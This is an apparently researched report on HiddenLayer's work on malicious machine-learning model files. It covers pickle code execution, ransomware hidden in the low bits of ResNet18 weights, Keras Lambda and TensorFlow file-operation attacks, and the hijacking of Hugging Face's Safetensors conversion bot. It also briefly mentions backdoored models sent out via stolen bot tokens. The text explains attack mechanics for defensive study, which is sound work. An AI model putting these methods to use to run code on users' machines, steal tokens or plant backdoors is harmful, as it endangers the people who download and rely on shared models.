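# HiddenLayer's research on malicious model files and the hijacking of Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service

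## How opening a model file can run code, and the ransomware demonstration of 2022

People who train machine-learning models usually save them as files and share them. A model file holds the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and sometimes also a description of its structure or a piece of program code. The largest public site for sharing these files is the Hugging Face Hub, where anyone can upload or download a model. Training is expensive, so many people start from a stranger's file. Several common file formats can also hold instructions, which a computer carries out when it opens the file. Whoever wrote the file can then run any program they choose on that computer, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

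HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, Texas, has published research on this problem since 2022. The company says three people who had worked together at the antivirus maker Cylance founded it in March of that year (HiddenLayer, 2022). It sells a model scanner, which checks a model file for dangerous content without loading it, and it raised $100 million from investors in 2026 (Arghire, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026).

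### What a model file holds

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which contain everything the model has learned. Programs store them, most often as 32-bit floating-point numbers, in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions.

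A running program holds tensors in memory as part of a network of linked objects, but a disk stores only a sequence of bytes. Serialization converts the objects into bytes, and deserialization converts them back. In PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, the function torch.save serializes objects and torch.load deserializes them. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that torch.save writes a ZIP archive. The raw numbers, which make up nearly all of a typical model file, are stored in their own entries, and another entry describes how to rebuild the objects around them. The danger is in this description, because PyTorch writes it in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format.

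### How pickle runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small machine inside Python. The machine has about 70 kinds of instruction and works on a stack, a pile of values that instructions can add to or remove from. *Never a dill moment* (March 2021), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, traces how the machine builds a list holding the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that maps 3 to 4. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, then a marker, the number 1, the text "2", an empty dictionary, 3 and 4. One instruction removes the 3 and the 4 and enters them in the dictionary. Another removes everything above the marker and adds those items to the list. A stop instruction ends the run, and the value on top of the stack is the result.

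Pickle's instruction language has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but it can do harm because it can call Python functions. It uses these calls to rebuild kinds of objects that programmers have defined themselves. Pickle does not store the code that defines such objects, only the name of a function or class and the data needed to rebuild them. On loading, one instruction imports the named function or class from a Python module and puts it on the stack. Another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. Ordinary PyTorch models depend on this mechanism, since loading one calls PyTorch's own rebuilding function for each tensor.

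The standard pickle reader does not restrict which existing functions a pickle file can refer to, so the file can use one that deletes files as well as one that rebuilds a tensor. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the file cannot define a new function and can only refer to those already on the computer. This limit gives little protection because Python comes with functions that run text as a program, and a pickle file can hold any text. Importing a module can also be enough to run harmful code, since Python runs code in the module as it imports it.

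When the unwanted call ends, the machine continues to the next instruction and rebuilds the model as usual. The user gets a working model and may have no reason to suspect that anything else happened.

### What was known before HiddenLayer

Python's developers had already warned in the manual for Python 3.1 never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. In 2021, Trail of Bits applied this warning to machine learning, where many practitioners had no security training and regularly exchanged pickle files. Python lets a program define its own restricted pickle reader, but Trail of Bits found that none of the machine-learning libraries it inspected did so.

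Trail of Bits also released fickling, a tool that translates a pickle file into readable Python without running it and flags suspicious calls. Fickling can also insert code, and Trail of Bits used it to build a PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the user's current directory and sent them to a remote server. So the central part of HiddenLayer's later attack, a PyTorch model that runs someone else's code when a user opens it, was public 21 months earlier. PyTorch's maintainers answered the report within two days, saying that they would consider adding warnings and that users had to judge for themselves whether to trust a third party's model. Trail of Bits did not think this was enough.

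Hugging Face went further in 2022 and began scanning every file users pushed to the hub. It ran an ordinary antivirus program, which did not cover pickle exploits, and a second scan that read the list of imports in each pickle file without executing anything. The hub displayed that list beside the file and highlighted suspicious-looking imports. Hugging Face told users that the scan was "not 100% foolproof" and left them to decide whether a file was safe.

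It was also experimenting with a replacement, the then-new Safetensors file format, which holds a short header and the raw weights, with nothing to execute. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the format was created to share weights in a way that could not run code. Safetensors files cannot store custom layers, as Snyk's *Vulnerabilities in deep learning file formats* notes, so the program that loads the weights must get the model's structure from somewhere else.

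Hugging Face and two partners later paid Trail of Bits to audit the Safetensors library. The auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. They found missing checks that let one file pass as two different formats, which the developers then fixed. The format has since become common, and PyTorch (2026) made torch.load open Safetensors files directly in version 2.13. In December 2022, though, pickle was still the default for PyTorch weights.

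### The demonstration on ResNet18

On 6 December 2022, three HiddenLayer researchers published *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022), which describes an attack that combines a pickle instruction with data hidden in a model's weights. They altered a copy of ResNet18, a small and widely used model that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, so that it launched ransomware when PyTorch loaded it. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Security researchers traditionally demonstrate an attack by opening the calculator program, but the three wrote that they chose something destructive so that people responsible for security would pay attention.

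The hiding place depends on how a computer stores a fractional number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale) and 23 for the fraction (the fine detail). Its value is, up to sign,

(1 + fraction / 2²³) × 2^exponent

Wickens and colleagues used the example of −0.0078125, which is −2⁻⁷ with every fraction bit at zero. Setting all 23 fraction bits to one almost doubles it, to about −0.0156. Setting only the last eight makes the fraction 255/2²³. The fraction is multiplied by 2⁻⁷, so the number changes by 255/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. Overwriting only the last three bits changes it by at most 7/2³⁰, less than a millionth of its size.

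Together, these tiny changes can hold a lot of data. One of the largest layers in ResNet18 is a tensor of 512 × 512 × 3 × 3, or 2,359,296, weights. It can hold about 885 kB using three bits of each weight, or 2.4 MB using eight. The whole model has about 44 MB of weights. Wickens and colleagues noted that some larger models could hold more than 9 MB in a single layer at three bits per weight.

The researchers wrote their payload, its length and a checksum into the lowest three bits of the weights in one layer. In the pickle part of the file, they added an instruction that started a short script. When someone loaded the model, the script read the lowest bits of each tensor as PyTorch rebuilt it, and used the checksum to recognise the layer with the payload. It then reassembled the payload in memory and ran it. In the researchers' video, the payload was a working 64-bit sample of Quantum, a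 ransomware family first seen in August 2021. Dark Reading, which interviewed Marta Janus, one of the three researchers, reported in *Machine Learning Models* that the test machine ran Windows 10.

The danger came from the pickle instruction, not from the weights themselves. A network only does arithmetic with its weights, and data hidden in their last bits only makes them slightly inaccurate until another program extracts it. The same altered weights in a Safetensors file would not run any code. The attack would work without any hiding, since the malicious program could be stored as text in the pickle part. Hiding conceals the bulky, recognisable part of the malware among millions of numbers, leaving only the short script that fetches it in the pickle part.

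The video shows that a hijacked model can run real ransomware when it is loaded. The evidence for other claims about the attack is weaker. Janus told Dark Reading that the model's accuracy was "not visibly affected". The arithmetic makes this very plausible, but the researchers published no accuracy figures from before and after the change, and instead cited earlier academic work on hiding malware in neural networks. They also said that antivirus products did badly against such attacks, but didn't name the products or give detection rates. The demonstration began with the malicious file already on the victim's machine. Janus suggested that an attacker might break into a public repository and replace a good model with a hijacked one. This was still hypothetical in 2022, and HiddenLayer returned to it in 2024 when it examined Hugging Face's conversion service.

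In The CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (2023), Tom Bonner said that the researchers were "by no means the first" to release such tools, and that they had wanted to take a known weakness to its logical extreme. He described the skill needed as "quite low", within reach of amateurs who string together other people's programs.

### Which formats could run code

PyTorch was one example. Wickens and colleagues also published a table of sixteen formats and judged that nine of them could run code when someone loaded a file.

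| Format | Used with | Could run code on loading (Wickens and colleagues, December 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| pickle | PyTorch, scikit-learn, Pandas | Yes |
| dill | PyTorch, scikit-learn | Yes |
| joblib | PyTorch, scikit-learn | Yes |
| NumPy | Python frameworks | Yes |
| TorchScript | PyTorch | Yes |
| HDF5 | Keras | Yes |
| ONNX | many frameworks | Yes |
| POJO | H2O | Yes |
| MOJO | H2O | Yes |
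| JSON | many frameworks | No |
| PMML | many frameworks | No |
| MsgPack | Flax | No |
| Arrow | Spark | No |
| SavedModel | TensorFlow | No |
| TFLite | TensorFlow | No |
| Safetensors | Python frameworks | No |

Snyk's list matches the table on all fifteen formats that appear in both, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so if one list drew on the other. The table has weaknesses. Wickens and colleagues described TorchScript as PyTorch's default format, whereas PyTorch's documentation treats it as a separate format with its own saving function. They also marked ONNX as able to run code without saying how, though Trail of Bits had recommended it a year earlier as a format that avoids pickle. Both can be right, since a format that avoids pickle can still run code in another way. HiddenLayer examined Keras and TensorFlow files in more detail in 2023.

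### Detection and advice

Wickens and colleagues tried to detect the payload in the weights using entropy, which measures how random a run of bits looks, and z-scores, which measure how far a value lies from the average. They had "limited success", typically only when the payload was a plain Python script, whose text has regular patterns. Replacing the lowest bits of ordinary weights with encrypted data changes very little, because both look random.

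HiddenLayer's researchers concluded that defenders should look for the code that runs when a model loads, and they published a set of search rules for suspicious pickle files. The scanner fickling missed one variant of the attack, which HiddenLayer reported before publishing its research. Fickling has since gained a stricter mode that lets a pickle file import only items on a safe list, as Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes.

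HiddenLayer had a commercial interest in the demonstration. It had launched its own scanner six weeks earlier (SiliconANGLE, *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models*, 2022), and Microsoft later used the scanner to check open models for its Azure AI catalog, according to a post co-written by Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president. But the advice in the 2022 publication did not require buying anything. It advised people who download models to open them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do little damage, and never on a company laptop. It advised people who publish models to choose formats that cannot run code and to sign their files cryptographically so that others can detect tampering. According to Hugging Face's guidance, signing guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe.

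Wickens and colleagues left out a remedy that PyTorch already had. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced a setting that limits loading to tensors and simple data types such as numbers, text and lists. PyTorch (2022) released it in version 1.13 on 28 October, but left it off by default. The developers of Haystack, a framework for language applications, proposed switching it on for every model they loaded. With the setting on, the pickle reader imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list. The instruction HiddenLayer inserted should therefore have produced an error, and the ransomware would have stayed in the weights without running.

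PyTorch made weights_only the default only in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change, called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and cited an attack in which an intern at ByteDance had put malicious code into saved models to disrupt large training runs. GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) records a flaw that let an attacker run commands even with weights_only turned on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records another, fixed in version 2.10, that let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, ranks Safetensors as the safest choice and describes weights_only as secure to the developers' knowledge, but with a much larger attack surface. PyTorch's current manual page, *torch.load*, still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

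Two weeks after the demonstration, HiddenLayer reported that other people had been using pickle to carry malware. *Pickle Files* (2022) analysed three files from public repositories, dating from January, July and November 2022, all before the report was published. Each tried to connect the victim's machine to a remote server, using attack software that both criminals and professional security testers use. Because the server addresses had appeared in other malware, HiddenLayer inferred that the files were not legitimate tests, but it acknowledged that it could not be sure anyone had used them in a real attack. The files are better evidence about pickle than about machine learning, because none of the three contains a model in HiddenLayer's listings, and one had the filename of a website icon.

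## Code in Keras and TensorFlow models, and the first suspicious files, 2023

HiddenLayer's research in 2022 dealt mainly with PyTorch and pickle. *Machine Learning Models are Code*, which the company published on 9 May 2023, describes dangers in TensorFlow, which Google develops, and Keras, a simpler library for building networks that runs on top of TensorFlow. A Keras file can hold a Python function that runs when someone loads the model, and a TensorFlow file can hold instructions that read and write other files on the user's computer.

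### Lambda layers in Keras

Keras supplies ready-made layers for common operations. For other operations, it has the Lambda layer, which wraps a Python function written by the model's author. The Keras manual recommends Lambda layers for simple operations and quick experiments, and harmless models contain them too.

Keras users could save their models in HDF5, a general format for large sets of scientific data. HiddenLayer considered HDF5 "relatively secure". The security group Talos had found flaws in an HDF5 image tool in 2022, but HiddenLayer found Keras easier to exploit. When Keras saved a Lambda layer, it converted the layer's compiled function into bytes with marshal, a module that comes with Python, and wrote those bytes as text in the file's description of the model. When Keras loaded the file, it turned the text back into a working function. It then rebuilt the network by passing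 a placeholder through the layers, which called the function before the user had given the model any data.

HDF5 only stored the text and returned it unchanged. The weakness was the Keras feature that turned the text into a function and ran it. Unlike a pickle file, a Lambda layer contains its own function. Python's manual warns against using marshal on untrusted data, as it does with pickle.

To test the attack, HiddenLayer wrote a script that added a Lambda layer to an existing Keras model and saved the result. Loading the altered model printed a message that it had been hijacked, which showed that the added code had run. The same layer could have run a harmful program. HiddenLayer did not report whether the altered model still made good predictions.

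The attack was already public in an online tutorial, *TensorFlow Remote Code Execution with Malicious Model*, whose screenshots date from September 2022. The tutorial used a Lambda layer to give an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded the model. It also added the layer to VGG16, a well-known image-recognition model, and warned that the result would not behave like the original without retraining. In their 2022 table of formats, Wickens and colleagues had marked HDF5 as able to run code, and the 2023 report explained how.

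### Safe mode and its gaps

According to HiddenLayer, Keras's developers had been adding code since December 2022 for a "safe mode" that blocks Lambda functions, but the attack still worked in version 2.11.0. HiddenLayer called that the latest release, though TensorFlow (2023) had announced version 2.12 on 28 March, six weeks before HiddenLayer published. Version 2.12 introduced a new file format, with names ending in .keras, and blocked Lambda functions in files of that format from loading unless the user switched safe mode off. In July, TensorFlow (2023) announced that version 2.13 made the new format the default for files with that ending.

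HiddenLayer's mistake made little practical difference because safe mode covered only the new format, a limit documented on TensorFlow's manual page for *tf.keras.saving.load_model*. The developers had also promised to support the older formats "in perpetuity", so upgrading to 2.12 did not protect someone who opened a malicious HDF5 file.

The problem received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, only in April 2024. The entry, CVE-2024-3660, accompanied *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), published by the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The center had notified Google in January. Google replied that the issue was not a vulnerability because Google's documentation covered it sufficiently. The center published the entry anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade to version 2.13 or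 later.

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3660* (2024), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which seems high for an attack that works only if the victim loads a malicious file. HiddenLayer gave 7.8 to a closely related flaw it found in TensorFlow Probability, an add-on for statistical models. HiddenLayer's *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) shows that one of the add-on's layers took text from an HDF5 file and passed it to pickle on loading. In the test, the victim's program explicitly configured Keras to accept this type of layer, so the flaw mainly concerned people who already used the add-on.

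The CERT Coordination Center acknowledged that the newer versions did not check models saved in the older formats, and advised people to save and load models in the new format as well as upgrading. Many still used HDF5, an older format. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) records that Keras 3 ignored safe mode when it loaded an HDF5 file, even if the user had explicitly turned it on, and gave no warning. The person who reported this asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3, and the record appeared in September 2025, more than two years after HiddenLayer had demonstrated the attack on the same format.

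In 2026, safe mode is still on by default, but users can switch it off for a model they trust. Researchers have kept finding weaknesses in it, including one in version 3.14.0 that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) describes.

### File operations in TensorFlow models

TensorFlow's own format, SavedModel, stores a model as a computational graph, which lists operations, such as multiplying two tensors, and how each result feeds into the next operation. TensorFlow has its own code for every operation, so a graph can run on a machine without Python. A programmer can call a Python function as an operation while experimenting, but TensorFlow does not save the function in the graph, so it works only inside the Python program that defined it.

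A TensorFlow graph cannot carry Python, but a model saved through Keras can carry it in the folder around the graph. *TensorFlow SavedModel with Lambda Layers containing malicious code*, from JFrog, a software company that scans models, explains that such a model comes with a separate metadata file. This file can hold the compiled Python of a Lambda layer, which runs when someone loads the model.

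The graph can still do harm because some of TensorFlow's built-in operations work with files. HiddenLayer tested these after reading in TensorFlow's security policy that a model may read and write files. Its first test model read a text file from disk and returned the contents as output. An attacker would need to see that output, but many online services return only a category such as "cat". HiddenLayer said it had also built an image model that leaked a file byte by byte in response to particular pictures, but did not publish it.

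A second test model wrote a short text file. HiddenLayer also published a variant that wrote outside the current folder. Writing a file does not run it, so an attacker would need one more step, such as replacing a script that another program runs later. The model can also change only files that the account running TensorFlow has permission to change. Within these limits, writing files is often enough to take over a machine. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* gives the example of overwriting the list of keys that allow remote login.

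The third operation lists the files in a folder. HiddenLayer published code for a model that would search the disk for web pages and replace them with pages an attacker could control remotely, but showed no results from running it. It also speculated, without demonstrating any of these attacks, that a model might poison training data, wipe a disk or act as crude ransomware by encrypting files with TensorFlow's arithmetic.

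These findings qualify the 2022 table, in which Wickens and colleagues had listed SavedModel as unable to run code on loading. In HiddenLayer's tests the file operations took effect when the model processed an input, not when it was loaded, so the entry was still right about the graph in a narrow sense. The distinction gives users little protection, because they load models in order to run them. In *Malice in Chains*, their slides for a 2024 security conference, Janus, Bonner and Wickens still held that a SavedModel graph cannot run arbitrary code directly, but gave the file operations as a way around this. They also reversed the table's entry for ONNX, listing it as "no code execution so far".

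TensorFlow's developers had known about the file operations for years. HiddenLayer ran its test models with a command-line tool that comes with TensorFlow. An early version of that tool, with a 2017 copyright line and from before TensorFlow 2.0, could already scan a model and report any operation that reads or writes files. HiddenLayer contributed by showing what an attacker could build from these operations.

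### Google's reply

HiddenLayer reported its concerns to Google before publishing. Google answered that the issue was "not severe enough for us to track it as a security bug". It recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox and said HiddenLayer could raise the issue publicly on GitHub. HiddenLayer objected that not everyone would use a sandbox, although they "almost certainly should", and that a malicious model could still do damage inside one, for example by stealing or altering training data stored there.

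Google's answer was consistent with its published policy, which HiddenLayer had read. Under that policy, TensorFlow models are programs and TensorFlow itself is not a sandbox. The file operations worked as designed, and they also have ordinary uses. JFrog points out that many models read their input data from a file the user names. Removing the operations would break those models. A scanner that looked only for their presence would raise many false alarms, so JFrog advises checking which files a model tries to reach.

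HiddenLayer had the better argument about how people behave, since a written warning protects only those who read it. The CERT Coordination Center made much the same point in 2024, observing that many newcomers were sharing models through public sites and might wrongly assume that a model would only compute predictions. HiddenLayer's objection to sandboxes is weaker because it applies to a sandbox that contains something valuable, and the center advised keeping valuable data out of reach. A sandbox with no private files and no network connection would stop most of the attacks HiddenLayer described. HiddenLayer also sold scanners, which gave it a commercial reason to stress the limits of sandboxes.

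Google has since made its warnings more explicit without treating the behaviour as a flaw. TensorFlow's current security policy tells users to assume that an untrusted SavedModel "effectively executes arbitrary code". It does not count problems that arise only from running untrusted models as vulnerabilities. It states that there are no good ways to detect malicious models, and again recommends a sandbox. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises developers to choose a safe file format before building a model, and names SavedModel among the common binary formats whose contents are hard to verify.

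### Suspicious files on VirusTotal

HiddenLayer also searched VirusTotal, a public website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products, for signs that other people were using these methods. It found four files, uploaded between November 2022 and February 2023, that were models, unlike the pickle malware it had reported in December 2022.

| Uploaded | Type of file | What it did when someone loaded it | Antivirus detections HiddenLayer reported |
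|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2022 | PyTorch, 57.53 kB | Opened a remote shell to the same computer | None |
| 17 November 2022 | PyTorch, 57.53 kB | Opened a remote shell to a private network address | None |
| 25 December 2022 | Keras, HDF5 | Printed "INFECTED" | Not stated |
| 4 February 2023 | PyTorch, 1.66 MB | Displayed a warning message | None |

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) analyses the three PyTorch files. One person in Taiwan uploaded the first two less than six minutes apart. Each held a tiny two-layer network, with about 7,200 weights and biases, and a pickle instruction that opened a reverse shell. A reverse shell connects the victim's computer to another machine and lets whoever controls that machine run commands on the victim's computer.

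The addresses the two files connected to suggest that they were a test. One connected back to the computer it was running on, and the other to an address that works only inside a local network. An attacker elsewhere on the internet could not have received either connection without additional software on the victim's side. HiddenLayer thought the files were probably for red-teaming, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, but it could not rule out a targeted attack.

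HiddenLayer also noticed that the harmful instruction was in the middle of the pickle data, whereas common tools add it at the beginning or end, and suggested that the author might have modified PyTorch's own code. In the listing, however, the instruction belongs to an extra entry, named "ignore", in the model's dictionary of weights. An author can add such an entry before saving the model, without changing PyTorch, so the instruction's position is weak evidence of unusual skill.

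The file from February 2023 was more elaborate. Its pickle instruction started a script that opened a second PyTorch model stored inside the same file. The script extracted a small program from the weights of one layer, saved it and ran it. The ransomware demonstration two months earlier had used the same method, but with three bits of each weight instead of 24. The hidden program displayed a message saying that the computer was compromised and that the user should check files properly next time. The program was originally named "benign.py", and the file reached VirusTotal about half an hour after the program was compiled. HiddenLayer inferred that the author, whether a researcher or an attacker, was testing whether antivirus products would detect it. The script also looked for the model under one fixed filename, so renaming the file would have broken the attack, which again suggests an experiment.

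The Keras file that HiddenLayer described in its May report was named exploit.h5. A user in Russia had uploaded it without logging in. HiddenLayer concluded that the file's author clearly meant to test the mechanism and was probably a researcher. The tutorial *TensorFlow Remote Code Execution with Malicious Model* supports this conclusion, since it uses the same filename and function name, "exploit". The function in the uploaded file also loads Python's operating-system module without using it, which would make sense if someone had copied the tutorial's code and replaced the harmful command with one that prints a word.

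The encoded function that HiddenLayer reproduced from this file decodes to a harmless image-padding function from an object-detection library, not the function that prints "INFECTED". Perhaps the file was a real image model with a test layer added, or perhaps HiddenLayer copied text from the wrong file. In the 2024 slides, Janus and colleagues showed what appears to be the same sample under the heading "It's happening already as well". The heading is true of experiments with Lambda layers, but HiddenLayer's own analysis showed no sign of an attack.

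HiddenLayer reported that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged any of the three PyTorch files, but that its own scanner detected all three. The failure to flag the two reverse shells is more significant because their commands were in plain text. The February file only displayed a message, although its method of hiding a program should have looked suspicious. The files were scanned without being opened as a normal user would open them, so an antivirus product on a victim's computer might still have blocked the shell once it started.

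The four files show that by early 2023 people outside HiddenLayer were building models that ran code, and that antivirus products missed at least some of them. HiddenLayer found the files on a file-testing site, where both researchers and attackers upload their work, and identified no victims.

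## The hijacking of the Safetensors conversion service, February 2024

In 2023, pickle was still the most common format on the hub, and Hugging Face was encouraging model owners to switch to Safetensors. To help them, it ran a free service that converted PyTorch files. On 21 February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how a malicious PyTorch file could take over that service.

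### How the service worked

The service was a Space, a web application that runs on Hugging Face's servers. A user typed the name of a repository, the place on the hub where an owner keeps a model's files. The Space downloaded the PyTorch file, opened it with torch.load and saved the weights in a new Safetensors file. It then submitted the new file in a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or refuse. The Space made these requests as SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account. It did this with the account's token, a secret string that lets a program act as that account.

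Anyone could ask the Space to convert any public repository without the owner's permission. This helped people who wanted a safe copy of a stranger's model, but it also let anyone choose which files the Space opened.

The service checked the files it converted. In a copy of the script from about August 2023, the program stopped if the new file was more than 1% larger than the old one. Otherwise, it reloaded the new file and compared every tensor with the original. These checks could catch a faulty conversion but not a malicious PyTorch file, because torch.load had already run any code in the file before they began.

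### The audit of 2023

Trail of Bits had described this attack more than nine months earlier, in its audit of the Safetensors library. The eighth of ten findings in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) was that the conversion script called torch.load without the weights_only setting, so a malicious model could run code during conversion. The audit's example was an attacker who uploads such a model to the hub and gains control of the machine that converts it.

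The auditors rated the attack as easy but left its severity "undetermined" because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on the hub or, if so, with what protections. They advised Hugging Face to warn users in the short term and, in the long term, to turn on weights_only if possible or else remove the script.

Hugging Face took only the short-term advice, adding a warning and a request for confirmation. Dahlgren and colleagues marked the finding "Resolved" in a review on 26 April 2023, although the script still loaded files in the same way.

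In the August 2023 copy of the script, Hugging Face warned that opening a pickle file was "inherently unsafe" and invited people who did not trust a file to use its hosted conversion Space instead. People running the script on their own computers saw this warning, but the Space's web page started the conversion without showing it. A warning there would have achieved little, since the person requesting the conversion could be the attacker.

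The reassuring audit summary that EleutherAI published described the Safetensors library fairly, but the conversion script less so, because the auditors had found a way to run code in the script and had not determined how serious the problem was.

*What is safetensors ?*, Hugging Face's documentation for its image-generation library Diffusers, said that a bad file would cause trouble for the hub and not for the user's own computer, and added "we're equipped with dealing with it". This confidence was partly justified, because the Space ran in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the server, and HiddenLayer agreed that most of the risk was not to Hugging Face itself. But SFconvertbot's token was also inside the container, so the isolation protected the server from a malicious file but did not protect the token.

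In January 2024, Hugging Face turned on weights_only, the remedy the auditors had recommended, in Transformers, its main library for loading models, according to its *Releases*. The conversion service, a separate program, did not get the same protection in time to stop HiddenLayer.

### What HiddenLayer did on the live service

HiddenLayer first ran a copy of the converter on its own machine. It took AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, and added an instruction that printed "hi". The word appeared when the converter opened the file, showing that the code had run. The conversion then stopped with an error about file size.

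HiddenLayer thought the error occurred because the added code had changed the size of the PyTorch file by more than 1%. This is doubtful, and something else may have caused it. AlexNet's roughly 61 million weights take up about 244 MB, and a short command adds almost nothing to that. Also, in the August 2023 copy of the script, the check raised an error only when the Safetensors file was the larger of the two, so enlarging the PyTorch file would not have triggered it.

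HiddenLayer still got past the check. Its code ran before the check and in the same Python program as the converter, so it could replace the checking function with one that raised no error. The altered model passed through the copy of the converter. HiddenLayer then submitted the model to Hugging Face's real service, which converted it and opened a pull request in HiddenLayer's own test repository.

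The strongest evidence came from another test on the live service. HiddenLayer made a model that sent a web request to an address the company controlled, and the request arrived from the machine running the converter. This showed that an outsider's code could run in the service and send requests out of it.

### Persistence, tested on a replica

HiddenLayer also wanted to know whether malicious code would stay in the service after the first conversion and affect the next user. It built its own Space to test this, rather than using Hugging Face's converter. The Space was built with Gradio, the toolkit behind the converter's web page.

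The replica ran whatever Python code a visitor entered, as a stand-in for torch.load, and then called a function that always returned "Hello World". HiddenLayer submitted code that replaced this function with one that returned "pwned". After HiddenLayer refreshed the page and entered a harmless input, the result was still "pwned", because the program had kept running between visits with the altered function in its memory.

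HiddenLayer concluded that it had "now proved" that an attacker could run code whenever someone converted a model, but its experiment showed only that a Space built with the same toolkit did not restart when a visitor refreshed the page. HiddenLayer did not report a test with a second user, or say how long the change would last before the Space restarted. The real converter probably behaved the same way, since one running program normally serves every visitor to such a page, but nobody demonstrated this on the live service.

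### Token theft and tampering

HiddenLayer inferred the most serious consequences rather than demonstrating them. It said that it did not leak SFconvertbot's token or take malicious actions on Hugging Face's systems, and that it stopped once it had confirmed its findings.

HiddenLayer had good reason to believe it could have taken the token. The converter needed the token to open pull requests, and the service's code showed that it read the token from an environment variable, a named setting available to any code running in that program. HiddenLayer had already run code there and received a message from it, so an attacker would only have had to include the token in the message.

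An attacker with the token could have posed as SFconvertbot and sent pull requests to any public repository. The requests could have offered a different model, a damaged one, or one with a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular signal. HiddenLayer gave defeating a face-recognition system and producing disinformation as examples, but did not build either attack.

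Tampering with models as other people converted them would have taken more work. HiddenLayer proposed replacing the function that saved the Safetensors file. The August 2023 copy of the script compared the saved tensors with the ones in memory, so a crude substitution would have produced an error. An attacker whose code was already running inside the program could have interfered with that comparison too, but HiddenLayer did not report trying it. For models for the Transformers library, the script was also meant to compare the original model's predictions with the converted model's. It loaded both from the same folder with identical instructions, so it seems to have compared a model with itself.

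To convert a private repository, its owner had to give the service a personal token. Malicious code in the service could have copied that token and used it to open the owner's other private models and datasets. HiddenLayer warned in its press release *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) that anyone who had entered a token was "liable to have had their token stolen", but it offered no evidence that anyone had stolen one.

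### Why a safe format did not help

The flaw was in the conversion service, and HiddenLayer considered Safetensors files safe to load. The converter had to read the old file before it could write the new one, and it read pickle files without restrictions.

SFconvertbot's standard message assured owners that the new file was "equivalent" to the PyTorch file and that no code could be put into it. An attacker who altered the model's weights during conversion would have made the first claim false, even though the file still could not contain code. The Safetensors format cannot show that weights have been changed.

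An owner looking at the pull request would have had little way to tell whether the weights had been altered. For one converted file of 261 MB, Hugging Face displayed a notice that the file was too big to show, its size, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. Weights can be altered without changing a file's size. Altering them does change the hash, but so does a legitimate conversion, because the two formats arrange the same numbers differently.

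Even large faults can go unnoticed. While tracing a bug, the user rvv-karma found that the Safetensors file in one Microsoft repository lacked the weights of an entire layer (*Updating `safetensors` variant of this model*). There is no sign that this was an attack, and it is not clear who made the file.

HiddenLayer's press release described finding malicious changes as "exceptionally challenging and time-consuming". This is true for someone who has only the altered file and must work out what its weights do, but it overstates the difficulty for an owner who still has the original. A conversion without tampering keeps every number the same, so a short program can find changes by comparing the two files tensor by tensor, as the conversion script itself did. The owner would need to know that the check was necessary and would have to run it outside the compromised service.

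### How many models were at risk

HiddenLayer gave several large numbers to show how far an attack might have spread.

| Figure | What it counts | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 42,657 | SFconvertbot's "contributions" on the hub | How many conversions owners accepted |
| 905 | All the models Google and Microsoft hosted on the hub | How many of them had accepted a conversion |
| 16,342,855 | One month's downloads of the models that had accepted a conversion, among the two companies' most popular | How many people used the converted files |
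| 3,836,972 | One month's downloads of a single Google image model that had accepted a conversion | How many people used the converted file |

In its press release, HiddenLayer called the 42,657 contributions "pull requests". The number may come from the activity counter on the profile page of Hugging Face's bot, *Safetensors convertbot*. The counter stood at 51,307 in a later copy of the page, and it does not separate accepted requests from the rest. The release also mentioned the 905 models in a sentence about companies that had relied on the bot, so a reader could think that all 905 had been through the service. HiddenLayer's technical report was clearer that the companies had accepted changes to only some of their repositories.

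The download figures are more useful, because they concern models whose owners had accepted a conversion. They don't show how many people used the models, though, since one automated system can fetch a model many times. Once an owner accepted a conversion, people using a recent version of the Transformers library would normally load the converted file without having to choose it. According to Hugging Face's *transformers 4.35.0*, the library had preferred Safetensors files since version 4.30 when a repository contained both formats.

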